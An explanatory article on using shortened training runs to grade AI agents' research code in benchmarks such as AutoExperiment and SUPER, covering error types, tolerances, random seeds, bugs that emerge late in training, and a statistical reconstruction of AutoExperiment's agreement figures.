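# Shortened experiments as tests of AI agents' solutions, and how to check them against the full-length versions

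## What is a curtailed experiment, and why do agent benchmarks use one?

A curtailed experiment is a machine-learning experiment that an evaluator has shortened, by training for fewer steps, on less data, or both, to stand in for the full version. Evaluators use these short runs to grade AI agents, which are language models that read files, write code and execute commands over many steps. Some benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing agents) ask an agent to write or repair a research project's code. The natural way to check whether that code works is to run the project's experiment, but this usually involves training a model, which can take hours or days.

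One task in AutoExperiment, the benchmark that Kim, Wilf and colleagues introduced in *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), uses a curtailed experiment. The agent gets a research paper, the paper's code with a function missing, and the command that launches the experiment. Here the paper is *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), which examines how to make image classifiers rely on the object in a picture and not on its surroundings. The missing function is the loss function, which measures how far a model's output is from the desired one and which training tries to reduce. The agent writes this function, trains a model for one epoch (one pass through the training data) on 10 images, and reports three values of intersection over union, a measure of how much two regions of an image overlap. The evaluator compares those values with the ones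 the original code produces in the same short run.

The original study trained its models for far longer. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the baseline models trained for 300 epochs, and the models with the extra loss function then trained for another 50. The short run only has to show whether the agent's loss function behaves like the one it replaces, so it doesn't matter that a model trained on 10 images for one epoch is useless as a classifier.

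One can test a function without training anything. *LMR-BENCH*, a benchmark of 28 tasks from 23 papers on language modelling, also removes functions from research code, but it evaluates the agent's replacements with unit tests, small programs that call a function on prepared inputs and check what it returns. Somebody has to write good unit tests for every function, whereas the experiment comes with the codebase. Unit tests may also miss how the function behaves inside a real training loop.

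*SUPER* (2024), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, used short runs before AutoExperiment did. Its tasks limit the agent to, for example, one epoch of training or the first 10 examples, so that no task needs a graphics processor (GPU) or more than 10 minutes of computing. The agent's numbers have to come within 0.01 of a human expert's. In *SUPER*, though, the short run is the task itself and doesn't stand in for a longer experiment. When a short run does replace a longer one, as in AutoExperiment, it can lead to the wrong conclusion about the longer one, and somebody has to check how often that happens.

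### What the full experiments would cost

The computing bill for the experiments is a product of four numbers: tasks, experiments per task, attempts per task, and hours per experiment. Take an invented benchmark with 100 tasks and 3 experiments in each. Agents behave somewhat randomly, so the evaluator lets each agent try every task 5 times. (Kim and colleagues, who presented AutoExperiment at the ICLR conference in 2026, found a significant gap between success on a single try and success within five.) If one experiment takes 4 hours on one GPU, the bill for a single agent is

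100 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 6,000 GPU-hours,

or 250 days on one GPU. Comparing ten agents takes 60,000 hours. And this assumes that each attempt runs its experiments only once, although an agent that debugs its own code may launch them several times before it submits anything. Now cut each experiment to 2 minutes. The same 1,500 runs take 50 hours.

The product leaves out the cost of running the agent itself, which can be large. PaperBench is an OpenAI benchmark in which agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) estimated that one 12-hour session with the model o1 cost $400 in model fees, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, normally has no training run to shorten, yet one pass of a frontier model cost between $715 and $935 in June 2026, according to leaderboard figures collected in *EarlyEval*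 (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Curtailment therefore saves much more money when training accounts for most of the total cost.

Researchers also cut costs in other ways that are easily confused with curtailment, the simplest of which is to run fewer tasks. Asgari, van Deursen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, sorted the tasks of SWE-bench Verified into categories by features such as source repository and description length, then drew from each category in turn until they had 100 of the 500. This cut the cost of evaluating GPT 5.2 Codex from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents, but predictions of their scores were much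 less reliable when the new agents ran on different software from the old ones.

EarlyEval, from September 2026, keeps all the tasks but can stop the agent partway through each one. After every step, two classifiers trained on the recorded runs of other agents estimate whether the agent will succeed or fail. The run ends once either estimate is confident enough. On SWE-bench Verified, Shi and colleagues could halt about 35% of runs at 95% accuracy. This saved 26% of all steps and changed each agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average.

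*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, July 2026) predicts a model's score on agent benchmarks without having the agent do the tasks, using the model's results on a small set of cheap, ordinary test questions. The average error was under 4%, and the method put about 85% of model pairs in the right order for less than 1% of the cost. Such a forecast describes a model in general, so it can't be used to check whether a particular loss function is correct.

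Grading code without running it is the closest alternative to a curtailed experiment, which runs the code only briefly. Both judge a single piece of work without the full experiment. In PaperBench's Code-Dev variant, a language model checks the agent's code against a list of requirements, which reduces the cost of grading one paper from $66 to about $10. But for o1, scores on Code-Dev and the full benchmark had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Starace and colleagues recommend the variant only as a noisy first indication, because in practice it is "infeasible to fully determine the correctness of code without running it".

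### The errors a short run can make

The *full test* is the experiment at its original length and data size. The *curtailed test* is the same experiment with fewer training steps, less data or both. An *attempt* is one solution that an agent submits for one task. The evaluator compares its output with that of the *reference solution*, which is the original code and is known to work. Two runs of correct code can produce numbers that differ in their last digits, so the evaluator also sets a *tolerance*, which is the largest difference from the reference solution's number that still passes.

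By convention, the full test's verdict is the standard. A full-length run can also miss a bug that never shows in the reported numbers, but the evaluator would have used its verdict if computing power were unlimited.

Statisticians have long used "curtailed" in a different sense. In a curtailed clinical trial, such as the one that *A stochastically curtailed two-arm randomised phase II trial design for binary outcomes* describes, the investigators can stop as soon as the remaining patients can no longer change the decision. *Multiple Category-Lot Quality Assurance Sampling*, a paper on disease control, gives the example of an inspector who plans 15 observations and will accept the lot if more than 7 are successes. If the first 8 are all successes, the inspector can stop, because the other 7 observations can't change the result. Stopping this way doesn't change the error rates. A curtailed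 machine-learning experiment, however, stops while the outcome is still open, so the omitted part might have reversed the result.

It can go wrong in two ways. A *false pass* is an attempt that passes the curtailed test and fails the full test. A *false failure* is an attempt that fails the curtailed test and passes the full test. Suppose an evaluator puts 100 attempts through both tests and counts the results (the numbers are invented):

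| | Passes the full test | Fails the full test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the curtailed test | 36 | 4 (false passes) | 40 |
| Fails the curtailed test | 9 (false failures) | 51 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of attempts passing the curtailed test that also pass the full test (36 of 40, or 90%). Evaluators can use it to judge how far to trust a pass on the curtailed test. *Recall* is the share of attempts passing the full test that also pass the curtailed test (36 of 45, or 80%). Low recall means that the curtailed test rejects many good solutions. The *false-pass rate* is the share of attempts failing the full test that pass the curtailed test (4 of 55, or about 7%). It can differ greatly from the share of curtailed passes that fail the full test (4 of 40, or 10%), because the two have different denominators.

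The *pass rate*, the share of all attempts that pass, is 45% under the full test and 40% under the curtailed test. The curtailed test gave the wrong result for 13 attempts, but the rates differ by only 5 percentage points because false passes raise the curtailed rate and false failures lower it, partly canceling out. With 9 of each, the two pass rates would be identical and 18 results would be wrong. The curtailed pass rate may be good enough for an evaluator who wants only an agent's average score, but one who wants to know which attempts are correct needs the whole table.

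### Matching and ranking

Everything so far assumes that a right answer exists and that the reference solution gives it. This kind of test, a *matching test*, checks whether an attempt gives the same numbers as the reference solution. The three overlap values in the AutoExperiment task, for example, can be high or low as long as they agree with the original code's.

Evaluators also use short runs as *ranking tests*, to compare how well several solutions perform. There is no reference output to reproduce, and the short run serves as a forecast of full-length performance. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) is a ranking test in which agents try to improve the hyperparameters of 30 research codebases. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that are fixed before training starts. The agent sees the result of a baseline run and then proposes five new configurations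 one after another, reading the logs as it goes. Each run gets about 10% of the original training budget, so the five runs together use about half the budget of one full training run.

Huai and colleagues repeated the exercise at full budget with three of their agents. On their main scale, 0 means no improvement on the baseline and 1 means reaching the published result:

| Agent | About 10% of the budget | Full budget |
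|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.191 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 0.018 | 0.151 |

The order stayed the same, although the gap between the lower two shrank from 0.130 to 0.040. On the three language-processing tasks, the order changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last of the three agents with the short runs (−0.025) and first by a wide margin with the full ones (0.722). Three agents are a very small sample. They also chose their configurations again at full budget, with full-length results to learn from, so the comparison covers the order of agents and doesn't show whether a given configuration that wins at 10% would win at 100%.

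People who select training data for language models also depend on ranking tests. They train small trial models on candidate datasets and keep the dataset whose model performs best. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) distinguishes trials that keep the same model but cut the training iterations or the amount of text from trials that keep the training schedule but shrink the model. Only the first kind are curtailed experiments. Using a smaller model makes it a different experiment, and evidence about such trials may not apply to curtailed ones.

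Evidence about matching also doesn't carry over to ranking. Suppose a one-epoch matching test has a precision of 95%. That figure measures how well the short run separates faithful copies of one reference solution from unfaithful ones. Now take two bug-free solutions that differ on purpose. One uses a high learning rate, improves quickly and then stalls, while the other uses a low rate, starts slowly and ends higher. After one epoch, the short run measures both correctly but ranks them in the wrong order. The precision figure doesn't reveal this problem because the evaluator didn't test ranking when measuring it.

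Conversely, short runs that rank solutions correctly may not be able to tell a faulty solution from the reference. Suppose short runs put twenty solutions in exactly the same order as the full runs. The *rank correlation*, the usual measure of how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, would be 1. One of the twenty might have a faulty loss function that lowers its accuracy slightly at every length. It would hold the same place in both orderings, so the perfect correlation would not show whether a short run can distinguish it from the reference solution. The two kinds of test can also have different criteria for success. An attempt that clearly improves on the reference solution does well on a ranking test but fails a matching test if the gain exceeds the tolerance.

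## How does a shortened experiment tell right code from wrong, and which errors does it miss?

If two programs start from the same random numbers, read the same data in the same order and do the same arithmetic, they produce the same result, however poor. An evaluator can therefore stop an experiment long before the model has learned anything and still find out whether the agent's code behaves like the original. This catches only errors that change the reported numbers before the run stops.

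### From a missing function to a verdict

Kim and colleagues built AutoExperiment from four machine-learning papers with public code. They found 85 removable functions in the four codebases, and each task leaves out one or more. The commands that launch the experiments come from each repository's README, the file that explains how to use the code. Running the same commands on the intact code gives the reference results.

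The agent writes the missing code, runs the command itself and reports the numbers. If *r* is the reference solution's result and *a* is the agent's, the result matches when

|*a* − *r*| ≤ 0.05 × |*r*|,

that is, when the two differ by at most 5% of the reference value. An attempt passes only if every result matches. A task with one missing function involves 6.08 experiments on average, and a task with five involves 11.55, presumably because five functions affect more of a paper's experiments than one does.

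Requiring every result to match makes false passes rarer, since a faulty function must escape detection in every experiment that uses it. It also gives correct code more chances to fail. For illustration, suppose random variation pushes a correct result outside the tolerance 1% of the time, independently in each experiment. With 6.08 experiments, a correct attempt would pass about 94% of the time (0.99 to the power 6.08). With 11.55, it would pass 89% of the time. So part of any drop in scores between one missing function and five could come from the scoring rule. The size of that part depends on how much the results actually vary.

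Because the agent runs the experiment, the test checks more than the function the agent wrote. An agent that writes a perfect loss function still fails if it launches the wrong configuration or copies the wrong line from the log. Copying the results from the paper probably won't let an agent pass, because those come from full-length training and will rarely match the output of a one-epoch run.

### What a useless model's score reveals

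Kim and colleagues print one agent's whole run on the image-classification task with the missing loss function. The agent trained the model for one epoch on 10 images, then evaluated it on 100 validation images. The model made no correct positive identifications. Its F-score, a standard measure of classification quality, was 0, and its three overlap scores were 0.00094, 0.0911 and 0.0013. Kim and colleagues don't state whether this attempt passed.

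One epoch on 10 images allows between one and ten updates of the model's weights, depending on how many images the program processes at a time (the batch size). For comparison, 50 epochs on the roughly 2,500 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007 would take 2,000 updates at a batch size of 64. After so few updates the model is still close to its random starting point, but it has already moved, and the loss function determined the direction. In the simplest form of training, each update is

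new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss,

where the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the agent's loss function has a different gradient from the original's, the weights end up somewhere else, the model's outputs change and so, usually, do the scores. A score of 0.00094 is worthless as a measure of the classifier but useful as a fingerprint of the code that produced it.

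The F-score of 0 is a much poorer fingerprint. With *TP* for true positives (objects the model correctly reports), *FP* for false alarms and *FN* for missed objects,

F = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

Without true positives, F is 0 however many false positives and false negatives there are. A correct loss function gives 0 here, but one with the wrong sign probably does too, and so might one that does nothing. An evaluator who compared only F-scores would pass all three. In this task, the evaluator has to rely on the overlap scores to tell them apart, since those scores can take many different values even when the model is bad.

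### Random numbers and tolerances

Training programs use random numbers to choose the initial weights and shuffle the data, and often to distort images or switch off parts of the network. A *seed* is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. In a long run, correct code usually reaches similar accuracy with different seeds. After one update, the result depends almost entirely on the seed. Three runs of the original code with different seeds might give overlap scores of 0.0004, 0.00094 and 0.0021 (invented numbers). A test with a 5% tolerance would then reject the original code if it compared any two of these runs.

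A shortened matching test therefore needs fixed seeds. The tool *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has the same requirement. It looks for errors in programs that spread training over many GPUs by comparing them with a trusted single-GPU version, and it gives both programs the same initial weights and data.

Even then the numbers may not agree exactly, because computers round every intermediate result and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Rounding can have a visible effect in BF16, a number format common in training that keeps only two or three significant digits. To separate rounding from real errors, Jiang and colleagues run the trusted program twice, the second time with random changes to the input about the size of a rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how much disagreement rounding alone can cause at each point in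 the model.

Even with fixed seeds, a correct solution can fail the shortened experiment. Suppose the original function draws two sets of random numbers, one to crop the images and one to flip them, and the agent's function draws them in the opposite order. Both versions are correct and should reach about the same accuracy after full training. But each crop and flip differs from the original's, so the scores after one epoch can easily differ by more than 5%, which would produce a false failure. This is an inference from how random-number generators work, and nobody seems to have counted how often agents' solutions fail for this reason.

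A relative tolerance adds a difficulty of its own near zero. *SUPER* uses an absolute tolerance of 0.01 instead, and the two rules treat the same results very differently. The table takes two of the agent's overlap scores as if they were reference values and adds three round numbers:

| Reference value | Passes within 5% of the reference | Passes within 0.01 of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | only 0 | 0 to 0.01 |
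| 0.00094 | 0.00089 to 0.00099 | 0 to 0.01094 |
| 0.0911 | 0.0865 to 0.0957 | 0.0811 to 0.1011 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| 0.85 | 0.8075 to 0.8925 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

For a score of 0.00094, the 5% rule allows a difference of 0.000047, which is usually enough to cover rounding errors but not any real randomness. The absolute rule would accept a score eleven times too high. Above 0.2, the 5% rule is the looser of the two. If the original code reaches 85% accuracy, the 5% rule passes a solution that reaches 81%, a gap that would count as a substantial result in many machine-learning papers. Short runs tend to produce scores near zero and long runs tend to produce higher ones, so in absolute terms the 5% rule is often stricter in the shortened test than in the full one.

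Tolerances can also be too tight. The CORE-Bench benchmark asks agents to reproduce published results using the papers' own code and data. Its developers avoided long experiments by excluding repositories that took 45 minutes or more to run. They ran each remaining task three times and accepted answers inside a 95% prediction interval, a range calculated to contain the next result 95% of the time. For three runs, the textbook formula gives the average plus or minus about five standard deviations. If all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the interval contains only that number.

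In December 2025 CORE-Bench's developers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the grader had marked agents wrong for tiny rounding differences on tasks where the developers' own results were fully deterministic. This problem and ambiguous task descriptions affected eight tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95% after the developers regraded those tasks by hand and dropped one task that nobody could reproduce any more. The errors had attracted little notice when the best agents scored about 20%, because the grader had fewer correct answers to reject.

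### SUPER and the missing full test

*SUPER*, from September 2024, shows how to make short runs repeatable. Its developers hired experts to write solutions for the 45 main tasks, and told them to use default settings wherever possible and to write down any choice another person might make differently, such as the batch size. "Different people completing the same task should get identical results", according to the instructions. If a solution took more than 5 to 7 minutes, the expert was to look for settings to reduce, for example the number of epochs or the amount of data. The developers then re-ran the solutions and checked that the answers stayed within 0.01 of the originals.

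These cuts became part of the task description, and the agent has to find where to make them in an unfamiliar codebase. The developers point out that this can make a task harder. Unlike AutoExperiment, the scoring gives partial credit, so an agent that gets three of four values right receives 75% of the credit instead of failing the attempt.

In SUPER, the short run is the task itself, so there are no false passes or false failures, and a correct answer doesn't show whether the same setup would work on the complete dataset. SUPER's expert tasks are still used in *AstaBench* (2025), a larger suite of tests for scientific agents.

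SUPER does test one stand-in check, however. A further 604 tasks, generated by a language model, have no expert solutions, so the developers checked only whether the right script ran for at least 10 seconds without an error message. They also applied this check to attempts at a separate set of 152 smaller problems with known answers, where it matched the correctness of the answers in 69% of cases. That isn't much better than failing every attempt. If the attempts came from GPT-4o, which got about 42% of these problems right with the same agent software, failing them all would have matched about 58% of the time.

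Some scripts ran past the check's 10 seconds and crashed much later because of a wrong setting. Others produced the right answer and then crashed while drawing a figure, so the check counted them as failures. The fact that a script runs is weak evidence that its code is right. AutoExperiment is a much stricter test because it compares the numbers.

### Errors that need more than one update

A made-up model with two weights, *v* and *w*, is small enough to work through by hand. Its output is *v* × *w*, and its loss is half the squared difference between the output and the target of 1. Training starts from *v* = 0 and *w* = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. After one update with the correct program, *v* is 0.1 and *w* is still 1, so the output is 0.1.

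If an agent writes the loss with the wrong sign, the first update moves *v* the wrong way, to −0.1, and the output is −0.1 instead of 0.1. One update is enough to catch this bug at any sensible tolerance.

Suppose the agent's code accidentally cuts *w* off from training, so that *w* stays at 1. This kind of bug is common in real code and causes no error message. After the first update the output is 0.1, as it should be, because *w* wouldn't have moved in the correct program either. Its gradient is proportional to *v*, which started at zero.

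| Updates | Output of the correct program | Output with *w* stuck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.190 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.439 | 0.410 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 0.756 | 0.651 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 0.998 | 0.958 | 4.0% |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | less than 0.01% |

More training doesn't always make a matching test more sensitive. With a 5% tolerance, code with this bug passes after two updates, fails after five or ten, and passes again after thirty. It passes again because the task is easy enough for *v* to solve alone eventually. If the full test has 100 updates, a shortened test with ten would reject an attempt that the full test accepts. That counts as a false failure, even though the bug is real. On a harder task that requires both weights, the gap would remain, and the one-update test would give a false pass.

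The effect in the artificial two-weight model also occurs in practice. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a tool that runs 18 quick checks on a model using a single batch of data. One check looks for inputs that have no influence on the output. It raised false alarms on healthy models because many networks, by design, start with some layers set to zero, and those layers block everything before them. The tool now repeats the check after one update.

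Other bugs leave no trace at all until a particular moment. Suppose the original program divides the learning rate by ten after epoch 30, and the agent's version has a typing error and waits until epoch 300. In a one-epoch run, both programs use the same learning rate throughout and their results agree to the last digit. No tolerance, however tight, can expose the mistake. (If the program instead lowers the rate after, say, 60% of the planned training, a short run with enough updates does reach that point, and the test can catch an error there.)

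### What each cut leaves untested

Evaluators can cut the number of training steps, the training data, the evaluation data or the size of the model. Shrinking the model isn't curtailment, but SUPER asks for small models as well as short runs, and the cuts often go together. Each cut leaves different code and conditions untested. Most of the table is inferred from how training programs work, because no study has measured how often agents' mistakes fall into each row.

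| What the evaluator cuts | What the short run may never exercise | An error that could go unnoticed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Late changes in the learning rate, resuming from a saved checkpoint, errors or instability that build up slowly | The program restores the weights from a checkpoint but forgets the optimizer's internal state | Jiang and colleagues document one slowly growing error; the rest is inference |
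| Training data | Rare classes, memory limits, code that matters only from the second batch onwards | A running average starts again with every batch | Inference |
| Evaluation data | Small differences in scores, unusual inputs, combining results from several batches | The program gives a small last batch the same weight as a full one | Inference |
| Model size | Memory limits, code that divides a model among several GPUs | One GPU looks up the wrong part of a shared table | Jiang and colleagues document such an error; that a smaller model would miss it is inference |

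The data cuts can hide errors. If a class appears in 2% of images, the chance that it's absent from 10 randomly chosen training images is 82% (0.98 to the power 10). In that case, code that mishandles the class will usually not affect training. Likewise, a bug that affects one validation image in 200 has a 61% chance of affecting none in a sample of 100.

A shortened experiment can miss an error that doesn't depend on a rare event, such as giving a smaller last batch the same weight as a full one. For example, suppose a model is evaluated on 110 images in batches of up to 100, and gets 90 right in the first batch and 5 of 10 in the second. Its accuracy is 95 out of 110, or 86%, but an agent's function that averages the two batch scores, 90% and 50%, reports 70%. If the evaluation is shortened to the first 100 images, there is only one batch, so the correct function and the faulty one both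 report 90%.

Shortened experiments can miss memory errors, because evaluators often cut the data to avoid running out of memory. SUPER's developers advised experts to use less data or smaller batches when a machine lacked memory. A solution that stores every intermediate result would crash on the full dataset but may run without trouble on ten examples.

The best-documented example of a slow error comes from Megatron-LM, a widely used program for training large language models on many GPUs. When Megatron-LM divided a model in a certain way, a faulty calculation made it look up the wrong word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Training continued, and the loss looked normal. Jiang and colleagues found that the loss differed by 3% from a correct program's only after 4,000 training steps, which took more than six hours. A test that allowed a 5% difference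 in loss would have passed the faulty program even then. Other scores might have diverged sooner. This is also only one bug, in a far larger system than AutoExperiment's research codebases, so it shows that slow errors exist but is weak evidence of how common they are.

### Looking inside the run

The same bug can be detected after a single training step with the right measurements. TTrace records the numbers that pass between the parts of the model, along with the gradients, and compares them with the trusted program's. Jiang and colleagues used it to detect 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM from one training step each. Another tool, TrainCheck, learns rules from correct training runs and checks for violations. Gwardys reports that it caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one step. A short run was enough to detect these errors, but the final score would not have shown them.

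Checks without a reference solution have done much worse on real bugs than on artificial ones. Gwardys inserted 17 kinds of silent error into 103 working models and others, and torchtest2 detected 78% of the errors. But of the 28 real bugs he took from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, only 3 were of a kind that a check on the model before training could detect. The same was true of only 3 of the 18 errors in TrainCheck's public collection. These results suggest that a test's success with artificial bugs can be a poor guide to its success with real ones. AutoExperiment has an advantage here, because the mistakes it has to catch are ones that agents make while writing code. The numbers don't estimate what AutoExperiment misses, since a shortened experiment also runs the data loading, the training loop and the evaluation.

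An evaluator could in principle add TTrace's comparison to a shortened experiment, but TTrace assumes that corresponding parts of the two programs have the same names and should produce the same intermediate values. This is reasonable for two versions of one training program, though an agent may write a correct function that reaches the right answer by different steps. AutoExperiment compares only the final numbers, so it leaves the agent free to choose the steps.

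## How closely did curtailed and full tests agree in AutoExperiment?

Kim and colleagues compared AutoExperiment's curtailed tests with the full tests once, on 92 attempts, and the two appear to have given the same verdict on 86 of them. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, and each task had one missing function. Kim and colleagues describe the 92 cases as 49 correct and 43 incorrect, without specifying which test decided that, and report two sets of figures for the curtailed test:

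| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.959 | 0.949 |
| Weighted | 0.959 | 0.922 |

The AutoExperiment paper concludes that the curtailed tests are "an effective proxy for the full experiments". Its whole account of the comparison is one paragraph and one small table in an appendix. It doesn't give the number of false passes or false failures, but the published figures are enough to work them out.

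### Reconstructing the counts

The 49 correct attempts could be the ones that passed the curtailed test or the ones that passed the full test. Suppose they passed the curtailed test. Precision is then a whole number divided by 49, and only 47 gives 0.959, so 2 of the 49 were false passes. Recall is 47 divided by the number of attempts that passed the full test, and 51 gives 0.922, the weighted figure. So 4 of the 43 attempts that failed the curtailed test must have passed the full one, and the other 39 failed both.

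This table is a reconstruction, not something Kim and colleagues published:

| | Passes the full test | Fails the full test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the curtailed test | 47 | 2 (false passes) | 49 |
| Fails the curtailed test | 4 (false failures) | 39 | 43 |
| Total | 51 | 41 | 92 |

If the 49 attempts were the ones that passed the full test, recall would be a whole number divided by 49. The nearest possible values are 45/49 (0.918), 46/49 (0.939) and 47/49 (0.959), and none matches either published recall. The first reading is also more natural, because AutoExperiment normally scores agents with the curtailed test.

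The reconstruction assumes that the column labels are right. If someone had swapped precision and recall, the 49 would be full-test passes, with 4 false passes and 2 false failures, and the precision would be 92%. Nothing suggests a swap, but the arithmetic is consistent with one.

On the reconstructed counts, the curtailed test accepted 2 of the 41 attempts that failed the full test, a false-pass rate of 4.9%. It rejected 4 of the 51 that passed the full test, or 7.8%. Its failures were wrong somewhat more often (4 of 43, or 9.3%) than its passes (2 of 49, or 4.1%). GPT-4o's pass rate was 53.3% under the curtailed test and 55.4% under the full test, so the short runs would have served almost as well for an evaluator who needed only its average score.

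### Agreement beyond chance

The two tests agreed on 86 of 92 attempts, or 93.5%, but some of that agreement would have arisen by chance. An evaluator who ignored the code and passed 49 of the 92 attempts at random would agree with the full test on about 46.3 attempts, or 50.4%. Since 51 of the 92 attempts pass the full test, about 27.2 of the random passes would be right (49 × 51 / 92), as would about 19.2 of the 43 random failures (43 × 41 / 92).

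*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement in excess of chance and divides it by the largest excess possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
= (0.935 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504)
≈ 0.87.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The curtailed test's agreement with the full test was about 87% of the way from chance to perfect. With only 92 attempts, the usual approximate 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.77 to 0.97.

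By comparison, *SUPER*'s ten-second check for crashes agreed with the correctness of the answers in only 69% of cases, although on different tasks.

Kappa gives false passes and false failures the same weight. It would still be 0.87 with 4 false passes and 2 false failures, but the test would then be worse for an evaluator who wants to be sure that accepted code is correct.

### How much can two false passes establish?

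The false-pass rate of 4.9% is based on only two false passes, so changing one full-test result could roughly halve the rate or raise it by almost half. If one of the 47 attempts that passed both tests had failed the full one, the rate would be 7.1% (3 of 42) and the precision 93.9%. If one of the two false passes had passed the full test, the rate would be 2.5% (1 of 40) and the precision 98.0%.

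A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The simplest formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down when counts are this small. For 2 out of 41 it gives a range from −1.7% to 11.5%, and a rate can't be negative. The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem. For a share *p* of *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

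[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Applied to the reconstructed counts, it gives:

| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 47 of 49 | 95.9% | 86.3% to 98.9% |
| Recall | 47 of 51 | 92.2% | 81.5% to 96.9% |
| False-pass rate | 2 of 41 | 4.9% | 1.3% to 16.1% |
| Agreement | 86 of 92 | 93.5% | 86.5% to 97.0% |

Two false passes among 41 faulty solutions are few enough to rule out a really bad test, but they can't distinguish a very good test from a mediocre one. If the curtailed test passed a quarter of all faulty solutions, the chance of two or fewer false passes among 41 would be less than one in a thousand. With a true false-pass rate of 10%, that chance would be about 21%. With a true rate of 2%, the chance of two or more would be about 20%. The result is therefore compatible with both rates, although one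 is five times the other.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the attempts as independent. All of them come from the same four codebases. If one experiment produces a score of exactly 0 whatever the loss function does, every faulty attempt that depends on that score has a better chance of passing. Survey statisticians adjust for such clustering by dividing the sample size by

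1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of cases per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. The 41 attempts that failed the full test average about 10 per codebase. With an invented but modest correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 21 independent attempts, and the interval for the false-pass rate would stretch from about 1% to 23%.

Kim and colleagues don't describe the two false passes or the four false failures, so a reader can't tell whether one more epoch or a few more images would have revealed the faulty code, or whether only the complete experiment would have.

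### What do "weighted" and "unweighted" mean?

The reconstruction uses the weighted recall of 0.922. The unweighted recall of 0.949 can't come from simple counting, because 47 out of 49 is 0.959 and 47 out of 50 is 0.940. It must be some kind of average, but Kim and colleagues don't define it.

The weighted recall of 0.922 can't be an average over the two outcomes, pass and fail, although software for calculating these scores often uses the term that way. Weighted recall in that sense always equals the overall agreement, and no whole number of agreements out of 92 gives 0.922 (85 gives 0.924 and 84 gives 0.913).

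A more promising guess is that the unweighted figures are averages over the four codebases, with each codebase counting equally, while the weighted figures take account of how many attempts each one contributed. The following division of the attempts is invented, but it reproduces all four published numbers:

| Codebase | Pass both tests | False passes | False failures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
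| A | 17 | 0 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.850 |
| B | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple average | | | | 0.959 | 0.949 |
| All attempts together | 47 | 2 | 4 | 0.959 | 0.922 |

Other divisions would fit too, so this invented example shows only that the guess is possible. If the guess is right, false failures were more common in codebases that contributed many successful attempts. In the example, codebase A has three of the four false failures and a recall of only 85%, and readers couldn't tell this from either published average.

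### Why are there 92 cases, and why did so many pass?

AutoExperiment has only 85 tasks in which a single function is missing. Their codebases deal with text-to-image generation (23 functions), guiding image classifiers with explanations (33), cartoon-like explanations of image classifiers (14) and fairness in recommendation (15). If the 92 cases in the comparison are attempts, some functions must have been attempted more than once.

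Kim and colleagues didn't always use the same number of tasks. In their comparison of prompting methods, GPT-4o's success rates include 38.9% and 27.0%. Neither is possible with 85 tasks, but 14 of 36 is 38.9% and 10 of 37 is 27.0%. So 92 isn't the paper's only unexpected sample size, though it is the only one of these that is larger than the set it came from.

The number of passes is also surprisingly high. Of the 92 cases, 49 (53.3%) passed the curtailed test, whereas GPT-4o's reported success rate with one missing function is 35.3% (30 of 85). If both samples had the same underlying success rate and the attempts were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Different agent software doesn't explain the gap either, since GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 16.2% to 38.9% across twelve combinations of prompting method and memory setting.

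Kim and colleagues may have chosen a sample with a more even mix of passes and failures, which would be a sensible way to study both kinds of error. Repeated attempts at easy functions would also raise the pass rate. The difference in pass rate matters because precision tends to fall when fewer attempts are correct.

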